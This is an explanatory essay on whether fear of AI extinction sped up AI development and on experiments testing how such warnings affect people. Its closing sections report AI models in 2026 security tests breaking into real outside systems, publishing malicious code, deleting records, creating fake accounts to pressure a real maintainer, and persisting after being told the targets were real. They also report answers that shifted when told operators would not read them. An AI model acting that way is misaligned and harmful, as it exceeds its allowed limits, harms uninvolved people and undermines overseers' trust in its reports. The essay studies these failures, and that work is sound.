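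Founders who worried about AI built safeguards into their companies, but these often failed under commercial pressure. DeepMind's ethics board held its first meeting in August 2015, but Google owned the whole company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because its members no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Investors objected, employees threatened to leave with him, and he returned within days. Metz and colleagues describe the central paradox as the people most worried about AI also being among the most determined to build it.

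### What would have happened otherwise

The documents prove that people founded these companies partly out of fear. Showing that fear sped up AI also requires showing that other people would have taken longer to do the same work.

Alton's *The end is nigh* reports that Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Musk told an interviewer that OpenAI existed because Page did not take safety seriously enough. One reader of the emails concluded that clearer conversation between Musk and Page might have prevented a great deal of harm, since DeepMind had no serious competitor until Musk funded one. Another reader doubted this, arguing that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and think they can do it best, so Musk would have found some other reason to join in.

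Events before 2014 suggest that a race was coming anyway. In the autumn of 2012 Hinton and two students showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. After the Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million, they held an auction among Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, and stopped it at $44 million so that they could join Google. None of the large companies was bidding out of fear of extinction. Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind and offered its founders more than Google did, but would not accept their conditions. According to a *Book review* of a history of DeepMind, Thiel had liked the company in 2010 partly because so few people believed in it. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

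Fear therefore probably mattered most around 2010, when a small amount of money could keep an unfashionable company in business, and much less once the method worked. But OpenAI still affected when chatbots reached the public. Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, but had been cautious about releasing its own chatbots. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google rushed out a competitor. Without OpenAI, such products might have come out a year or several years later, though nobody can say how many.

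Even people who agreed on how much fear hastened AI development could disagree about whether it did more harm than good, because the warnings may also have drawn more people into safety work. Suppose, using invented figures, that without the warnings a dangerous system would arrive in 2037, and 200 people would work on safety from 2025 until then, for a total of 2,400 person-years. If the warnings brought the date forward to 2032 but raised the number of people to 1,100, the total would be 7,700 person-years, despite the five fewer years. The comparison would be worthless if safety depended on slow political agreement rather than research, or if most of the extra researchers achieved little.

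### The climber and the chalk

That calculation assumes that safety work makes people safer. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that it may do the opposite. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Nobody should give it to her, because a fall from four feet may break a few bones, while one from much higher would kill her.

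They compare the chalk to safety measures for AI. Their argument assumes that AI will fail badly at some point, and they define such a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. They expect the failure to be worse if the AI is more powerful when it happens. By preventing early failures, safety measures allow AI to become more powerful before the first bad one. If people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, then they shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

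The philosophers doubt the optimistic view that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, because every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people and equipment. They also think that each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while a powerful machine can do enormous damage without being precise. If people used AI to improve safety, safety and danger might stay roughly equal, but a brief lapse could then be fatal.

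Another reply is to reduce the damage from a fall instead of preventing it, as a net under the climber would. The philosophers answer that this meets the same obstacles, and that nobody can undo a death. They make a partial exception for handles fixed to the rock. These would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall, so they might be worth having.

The most important objection is that the first failure may not be the only one. The philosophers consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack a bigger one, but it is obviously right if the town and the city will be attacked either way. The philosophers reply that the later attacks may not be certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. They concede that this complicates the result.

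Their case therefore depends on small disasters helping to prevent large ones. An accident that killed 20,000 people would lower the expected number of deaths if it reduced the chance of one that killed all 8 billion by more than 1 in 400,000. But nobody knows whether it would. Governments might respond by stopping the most dangerous work, as Amodei's theory of a "watershed moment" would predict, or companies might fix that particular fault and carry on with more confidence. An accident could also convince a military that AI makes a good weapon.

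One reader of Cappelen and colleagues on LessWrong objected that the main safety measure Yudkowsky now argues for is to stop building more powerful AI, which would hold development at its current level. Cappelen and colleagues themselves suggest that their argument might support bans on some research or restrictions on computer hardware, so it threatens only safety work that helps development continue. Another reader admitted that the criticism applied to his own alignment proposals, but noted that companies were rushing ahead without any promising methods. If companies will build more powerful AI with or without safety work, withholding that work achieves little.

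The assumption that AI must fail is also open to doubt. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) responds to a related paper by Cappelen, Hawthorne and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, and argues that the three haven't shown that extremely powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with people.

### Does alignment research speed up AI?

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the danger comes from the power a superintelligence would provide, whether or not people control it. He worries that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way to kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus. A superintelligence could help people find it much sooner. An aligned system might refuse to help, but others can remove that restraint or train a system without it. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that he could alter a freely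 available model for a few hundred dollars to make it far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus.

Nielsen argues that alignment research protects people from a machine that escapes control but also makes AI easier to sell. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano began to develop in the mid-2010s. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. Earlier chatbots were often offensive. The method made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success brought enormous sums into the AI race. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something nearly as bad, more likely, though he says he has never so desperately hoped to be wrong.

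Many readers asked whether he wanted companies to build superintelligence without aligning it. He said no, and compared alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which helps but would not get her to the Olympics if she trained nothing else. He wants more people to work on defences and institutions outside the companies, and suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society.

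Human feedback clearly helped ChatGPT succeed, but how much time it saved is conjecture. Christiano argued in 2023 that simpler training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well, so the companies would not have had to wait long for a usable product. Nielsen's own account partly supports this argument. He points out that companies pay for alignment because customers want it, which implies that they would have paid someone to make chatbots polite even if no one had feared extinction. If so, each worried researcher speeds up AI less than Nielsen suggests, but also adds less safety beyond what the market would have supplied anyway.

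The argument also applies better to some research than others. A technique that makes a model more obedient is worth money to its developer, but a test that reveals a dangerous ability is more likely to delay a release. The government institutes spend much of their time on such tests. Nielsen has a stronger point about open models and foreign armies, because a test in London or Washington cannot stop someone else from removing the safeguards.

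### The backlash of 2023 and 2024

As these warnings became more prominent, they drew new opponents. Within days of the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers known for their work on the harms of language models published a reply. They objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They also wanted regulation, but of what companies were already doing.

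Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, AI researchers at Google and at universities in Montreal, made a fuller version of the case in the magazine Noema later in 2023. They considered extinction by a rogue AI possible but very unlikely. They argued that legislators can pass only so many laws a year, so making extinction a global priority would take attention from surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions. They compared the risk of extinction by AI to that of an asteroid strike, on which governments spend relatively little because other problems are more pressing. They also thought that rules meant to prevent extinction might do harm. For example, a ban on releasing models openly might make them harder to inspect and help a few companies monopolise the market.

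They conceded that talk of rogue machines draws the attention of politicians and the public to AI safety, but feared that such an emotive subject might backfire. The concession weakens the objection that attention is limited, because the total may grow. If politicians spend 100 hours a year on AI and give 40 of them to present harms, fear might raise the total to 200 hours and cut the share for present harms to 30%, which would still be 60 hours. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms.

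Other critics thought AI was advancing too slowly. The "effective accelerationists", a movement that began online in 2022, wanted as much technological progress as possible and saw caution as the real danger. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI would cost lives, and that preventing AI that could have saved them was a form of murder. Ben Goertzel had made this argument from disease half jokingly in 2010, but Andreessen's firm had billions of dollars to invest. Andreessen listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemy ideas, rejecting Yudkowsky's concerns as well as Gebru's.

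Contempt for the warnings predated the letters of 2023. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy collected insults such as "luddite", "technopanic" and "AI weenies". He also labelled some doubters "deniers" and compared them to people who reject climate science. The letters made regulation a real possibility, which gave investors and companies a reason to fund hostility to the warnings.

In 2024 the two sides disagreed over SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener proposed and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety helped to sponsor. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to keep it from causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The state could have sued developers that didn't comply. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported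 the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it judged models by their cost and size instead of by how people used them. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. The objection had some merit, since the price of training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But a rule for small models would have covered far more companies, and opponents were already complaining that the bill would hurt start-ups.

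Fear of catastrophe helped produce the bill, but it is less clear that fear also defeated it. The companies had ordinary commercial reasons to fight a law that would have exposed them to lawsuits. Newsom signed seventeen other AI bills within about a month, so he was not hostile to regulating AI in general. Many of those bills dealt with present harms such as fake sexual images and deceptive election advertisements, which suggests that in California, at least, warnings of extinction had not kept legislators from addressing them. A year after the veto, he signed a narrower law by Wiener that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

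## Experiments on what warnings of extinction do to people

Experimenters can learn more about how warnings of extinction affect readers by showing a warning to people chosen at random, then comparing their answers with those of people who didn't see it. California's record on AI bills can't show these effects.

### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran the largest such test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT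 had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject would differ between groups.

Readers of the warnings rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe for humanity than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. They did not become less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first experiment, they also rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing these present harms. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

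One result suggested that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher. The margin of error implied by the published figures is about 0.3 points either way, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely, though a very small drop is still possible.

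The experiment measured readers' concern only in the minutes after they saw a few headlines. A reader can rate two dangers equally high, but a newspaper editor with one space on the front page has to choose between them, as does a foundation with a fixed budget or a minister with time for one bill. Because the experiment supplied the headlines, it can't show which stories editors would drop to make room for ones about extinction. Newspapers might stop investigating biased software even if readers remained just as concerned about it.

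When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. To learn whether it does in practice, researchers would have to follow grants, news coverage and laws over several years and estimate what would have happened without the warnings. They couldn't randomly assign warnings to whole governments, so their answer would be less certain than Hoes and Gilardi's.

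### How far people change their estimates

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes, and then took audience questions for another 13 minutes. Audience members completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched both sets of answers for 89 people.

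The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to impede them. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Both figures overstate how persuasive the event was. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares took the middle of each range as the answer. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which counts as a 20-point jump even if only a few people near the middle changed their answers. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't move at all. As for the global priority, 93% agreed before the talk, so the rise to 96% is two more people. The share who agreed strongly rose more clearly, from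 73% to 85%.

These people had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about a book with an alarming title, and many already thought the danger was high. The matched answers also leave out half of the roughly 180 people who attended. Forty people completed only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced.

There was no control group either. After an hour with a speaker, people may give the answer he seems to want, even anonymously, or answer differently just because someone has asked them to think again. If more people had wanted to come than the hall could hold, the organisers could have drawn lots for seats and surveyed those who lost. A second survey a month later would have shown whether the change lasted.

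The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin had asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares suggest that this question may have influenced experts more, but two experts lowering their estimates is too few to support much of an explanation.

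*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), an informal poll by Nathan Young and a colleague at the research group AI Impacts, shows why a control group is useful. They asked Americans to estimate the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. One argument was a dummy that they introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

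In the main round of 500 people, the ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. Among all the participants, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. People rated the dummy argument, a paragraph about music, as the third most compelling of the eleven, although it did little to raise their estimates. If people had been asked only how compelling the arguments were, the dummy would have looked like a strong case for fearing extinction.

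People's answers also depended on how the pollsters asked for a probability. People gave lower figures when they could press a button marked "less than 1%", and they changed their answers more often when they used a slider, perhaps because they couldn't set it to the same spot twice. In an early round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. Arguments about people misusing AI or losing control of ordinary human processes did best. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, but a commenter noticed that the expert estimate it cited was around 5%, which was lower than many participants' initial estimates.

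Short warnings about AI had produced modest changes before. In *"Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI"* (2021), Bingaman and colleagues had some Americans read a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and could spell the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% in that group, 59% among those who read that AI could improve lives, and 58% among those who read neither message. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

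### Fear with and without a remedy

Psychologists studied frightening messages long before anyone tested warnings about AI, mostly in campaigns about health and road safety. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that stresses a threat to change what people do. According to the textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*, the theory researchers now use most often is Kim Witte's 1992 Extended Parallel Process Model.

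In Witte's model, people who meet a warning first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If they think not, they ignore it. If they are alarmed, they then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. An efficacy message is the part of a warning that says the action works and that they can do it. Columbia University's *The Extended Parallel Process Model* uses seat belts as its example. Drivers who fear a crash will put on a seat belt if they trust it to protect them. If they think belts are useless, they will reject the message, for instance by deciding that the danger is exaggerated, because that is the only way left to feel better.

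In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen tested the theory by combining the results of about a hundred studies. They found that stronger fear appeals persuaded people more, though the effects were small. People changed their behaviour most when a strong threat came with a strong efficacy message, and reacted most defensively when a strong threat came with a weak one.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015), a larger review, covered 248 groups totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so a typical person who received the frightening message ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it did not. Fear appeals also worked better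 for things people do once, such as having a vaccination, than for things they must keep doing.

Both reviews support including a remedy in warnings, but they differ on what happens without one. Witte's model predicts that badly frightened people will turn away from the warning. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear alone still had some effect in the intended direction, and found no conditions in which it reliably backfired. This counts against the claim that frightening people is bound to paralyse them. But most of the studies dealt with things a person can do alone, such as giving up smoking. No individual can make a superintelligence safe, so a warning about AI has to persuade people that a law or treaty would work and that their support would help bring it about.

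*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment on warnings about AI that Johanna ran for her master's degree at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read articles explaining that powerful AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused only on the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope. The control group read none of the articles.

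The frightening article raised people's sense of danger the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk to humanity's existence "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support averaged highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article had more confidence that regulation would work, and they found it more believable than the frightening one.

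This fits the older research well, but there was only one article of each kind, so some other feature of the writing might explain the differences. Johanna asks readers to be cautious because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. People reported what they intended to do in the next six months, such as reading more about the risks, but nobody checked whether they did it.

Frightening articles may also weaken people's confidence in the remedy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how readers see it, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind, they also gave 97 people extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One extract compared AI with nuclear weapons and said the clock was ticking.

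After reading these extracts, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. The data on testing were about 37 times as likely if views had changed as if they hadn't. The results were inconclusive on whether readers had become more worried about losing control of AI, the central fear in most warnings of extinction.

The loss of confidence in testing could matter a great deal, since testing is a large part of what safety researchers offer. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may account for part of the change. Another 718 people answered the same questions after reading neutral articles. Comparing the two groups would have helped to show how much of the change came from the questions, but Hou and colleagues compared the frightened readers only with their own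 earlier answers.

### Sharing a warning and making an effort

Calling something a priority is much easier than acting on it. Climate researchers have tested this difference on a far larger scale than anyone has for AI. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu and colleagues tried eleven kinds of message or exercise on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. They asked participants what they believed, which policies they supported, and whether they would share climate information on social media. Participants could also have real trees planted by doing the tedious task of searching screens full of numbers.

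A gloomy message meant to arouse negative emotions increased sharing on social media the most, by about 12%, but it reduced the effort people put into the tree-planting task. None of the eleven approaches increased that effort, and several others lowered it. If warnings about AI work the same way, they could spread alarm on social media without getting people to do anything difficult. However, climate change was already familiar, and many participants had probably decided how much they would do about it. AI risk is newer to most people, so the result may not carry over.

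Support for climate policy rose most, by about 2.6%, when people wrote a letter to someone in a future generation. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a trial with 1,654 people that instead used AI to write personalised letters to participants from a future person or a future child. People who received the letters felt worse than the control group about a future in which society failed to act, and better about one in which it succeeded. The letters had no detectable effect on what people did.

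In the same trial, people tended to support climate policy more if they thought the good future was likely, and also if they thought the bad one was, though the link was somewhat stronger for the good future. These are only correlations, and people who already support a policy may be more inclined to think it will succeed. Still, the results are what one would expect if hope of success matters as much as fear of failure.

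### Making a distant risk feel close

Perhaps people do so little because the danger seems unrelated to their own lives. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system to make it feel relevant. Participants answer questions about their circumstances. The system then invents the start of an event that might happen to them, and they continue the story in their own words while it suggests the next few events. Most of the practical detail comes from the system and most of the feelings from the participants.

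In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the treatment group used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, the treatment group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. Neither experiment was about AI risk. Each had two comparison groups. One read an expert's story on the same general subject, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

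| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy views, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy views, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (may be chance) | 0.67 |

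The system made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed policy views much more on satellites than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this, because satellite security divides people less. They also replaced the two policy questions with seven that were more sensitive, so the difference may come partly from better measurement. As at Harvard, people who knew little about the subject changed most. On science funding, those who knew more hardly changed their policy views.

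Such a story would be harder to write about extinction. Someone whose satellite navigation has failed can describe getting lost on the way to work, and then the next day, but a story in which everybody dies has little daily life to describe. The method might work better for earlier stages, such as when a hospital depends on an AI system its staff can no longer overrule.

### What campaigners have found

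In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers wrote eighteen messages on six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

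Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and that the resulting pressure will lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers outside their own experience, but the survey tested none of these explanations. The ranking also doesn't show that the last-place message has no effect or that the winner has one, because respondents had to choose a most and a least compelling message even if they found all four moving or all four dull. Johanna's experiment, which did have a control group, found that an article about existential risk could increase support for both regulation and a pause.

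The strategy also assumes that the same rules would deal with both kinds of danger. A law requiring companies to retrain workers they replace would address the fear about jobs, but it would not make a superintelligence care about people.

A real incident may persuade people more than any choice of theme. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who registered their reactions on dials as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified,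 and catastrophe no longer sounded like science fiction to them.

The result gives at least a little support to the theory of a "watershed moment" that Amodei and Yudkowsky discussed in 2013. But the firm had also changed other parts of the script. For instance, it now admitted that the subject sounded like Hollywood, and it dropped a weak argument about AI making people stupid. No group heard the new script without the break-in story, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from that story.

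Engagious also found in its first round that people supported all six policies it described, including government testing of AI systems and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners may not need fear of extinction to win approval for proposals like these, though they may still need it to make people care enough to vote on the issue, which the groups did not test. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. One woman, who in Witte's terms accepted the threat but wasn't sure of the remedy, asked who was "regulating the regulators".

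### The effect on safety work

No study has measured whether public fear changes the amount or quality of safety work. The experiments measure only opinions, intentions or performance on small tasks. For fear to increase safety work, worried people would have to donate, pass laws or change careers, and those actions would then have to lead to useful work.

The closest attempt is a survey of people who could do safety work themselves. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including part of Bill Joy's 2000 essay, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Field found no clear difference in how the passages affected the participants' views.

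That doesn't show that warnings fail to move experts. If the passages were shared out evenly, each had about 28 readers, so a simple comparison of two groups would probably have missed any difference smaller than about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is more than twice the average effect in the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and 77% of those agreed, before reading anything, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who worried least also knew least about ideas such as instrumental convergence. Learning about such ideas may make people worry, or worry may lead people to read about them.

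In a better study, researchers could choose 200 university departments, arrange talks about extinction at a random half, and count how many students from each group were working on safety three years later. Reviewers who didn't know which departments had held the talks could judge the quality of the research. This would still miss any effect that fear had on companies and governments, such as encouraging them to race.

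Even a very large survey might miss the people who matter most. If one reader in a million responded to a warning by paying for a new research institute, an experiment with 10,800 people would have only about a 1% chance of including such a person. An average over thousands of ordinary readers is a poor guide to how fear affects someone like Musk, who paid for safety research and helped to start an AI company.

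## What AI models of 2025 and 2026 show about indifference

None of the AI systems used in 2025 and 2026 was a superintelligence, so their behaviour can't prove or disprove a prediction about machines that nobody can stop. It can help with the narrower question of whether companies' training has made their models care about people at all. If it has, a model should give some weight to a stranger who gets in the way of its task. In the summer of 2026, several models came across such strangers by accident.

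### Four break-ins during security tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. By September, when it published a long assessment, it had found a fourth case. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. The tests ran without the safeguards that stop Anthropic's released models from hacking.

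In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and fifteen outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes the computers all belonged to security companies that check new software. The model used login details from one of the computers to enter a company's live database. It had also looked for money online to pay for something it needed to open an account. That search is a small example of instrumental convergence, since the model needed money only to finish the exercise.

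Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data and also deleted records. An unreleased research model lost its intended target when the test shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target and attacked an unrelated company, stopping when it recognised the company's name. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

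Anthropic at first treated these cases as close to honest mistakes, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It now blamed recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

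To test for bias, Anthropic's researchers took each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received and showed it, on its own, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps.

The researchers also replayed the incident from just before the model decided to publish the program, and added hints that the internet was real. The hints raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Only telling the model bluntly that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the program as planned, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

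### The maintainer who was real

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, had a similar accident that July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the change. Nobody was harmed, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

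In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident to test whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They added up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test, or that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of added information. Another program generated the replies from the outside world, so the model could not hurt anyone.

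The added information did not lower the rate of attack, and Mythos 5 carried on in every run even with all sixteen pieces. Yet when the researchers paused the task and asked, it needed only about four pieces to answer, more often than not, that the attack was outside the test and would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

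Other models behaved in the same way, though less consistently. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they would call the attack harmful if asked. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also report a broader test with 100 invented hacking exercises. In each one, a model could attack someone unconnected to the exercise. The Mythos and Opus models in the table are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

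| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
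| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model's reasons for not attacking matter as much as its attack rate. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mainly because it ran into difficulties or expected to. In the worked example about land, a system left people alone only while fighting them was not worth the effort. Attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, which looks uncomfortably like the same pattern. Anthropic's newer models are even more capable and attacked much less, so the trend isn't inevitable.

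### Indifference, confusion or poor generalisation

The kindest explanation is that the models failed to notice where the simulated part of the test ended. In August, AISI was not yet sure when its agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Confusion doesn't explain the later experiments well. A confused agent should stop when somebody corrects it, and Mythos 5 mostly didn't. A confused agent should also make mistakes in both directions, but Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen plainly bad arguments that models gave when asked about the maintainer, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a fake person, although many real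 programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as suspicious, although that was the correct year.

Complete indifference is hard to reconcile with how these models reasoned, because a machine that gave people no weight would have no need to argue that they were fake. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. Its written reasoning in those runs never treated both the computers and the people as real. When researchers asked the unreleased model whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 replies. It continued anyway in 210 of those 225, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it did.

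The excuses might still be a way of writing that training rewarded, with no concern behind them. An admission of possible harm appeared in 13% of Mythos 5's ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. Its answers therefore depended partly on whether the question was described as private, which makes them weak evidence of what it would do.

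The third explanation is poor generalisation. A model may learn in training to answer a question about harming strangers correctly, but not apply that answer many hours into a difficult task. This fits the gap between what the models answered and what they did. It also fits an experiment in which Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then. That may be why one blunt sentence placed immediately before the decision worked for Anthropic, while sixteen pieces of information in a long summary failed for AISI.

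Poor generalisation seems the best of the three explanations, though the evidence is indirect. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to its details. They also looked only at hacking tests, where models are assigned to attack systems.

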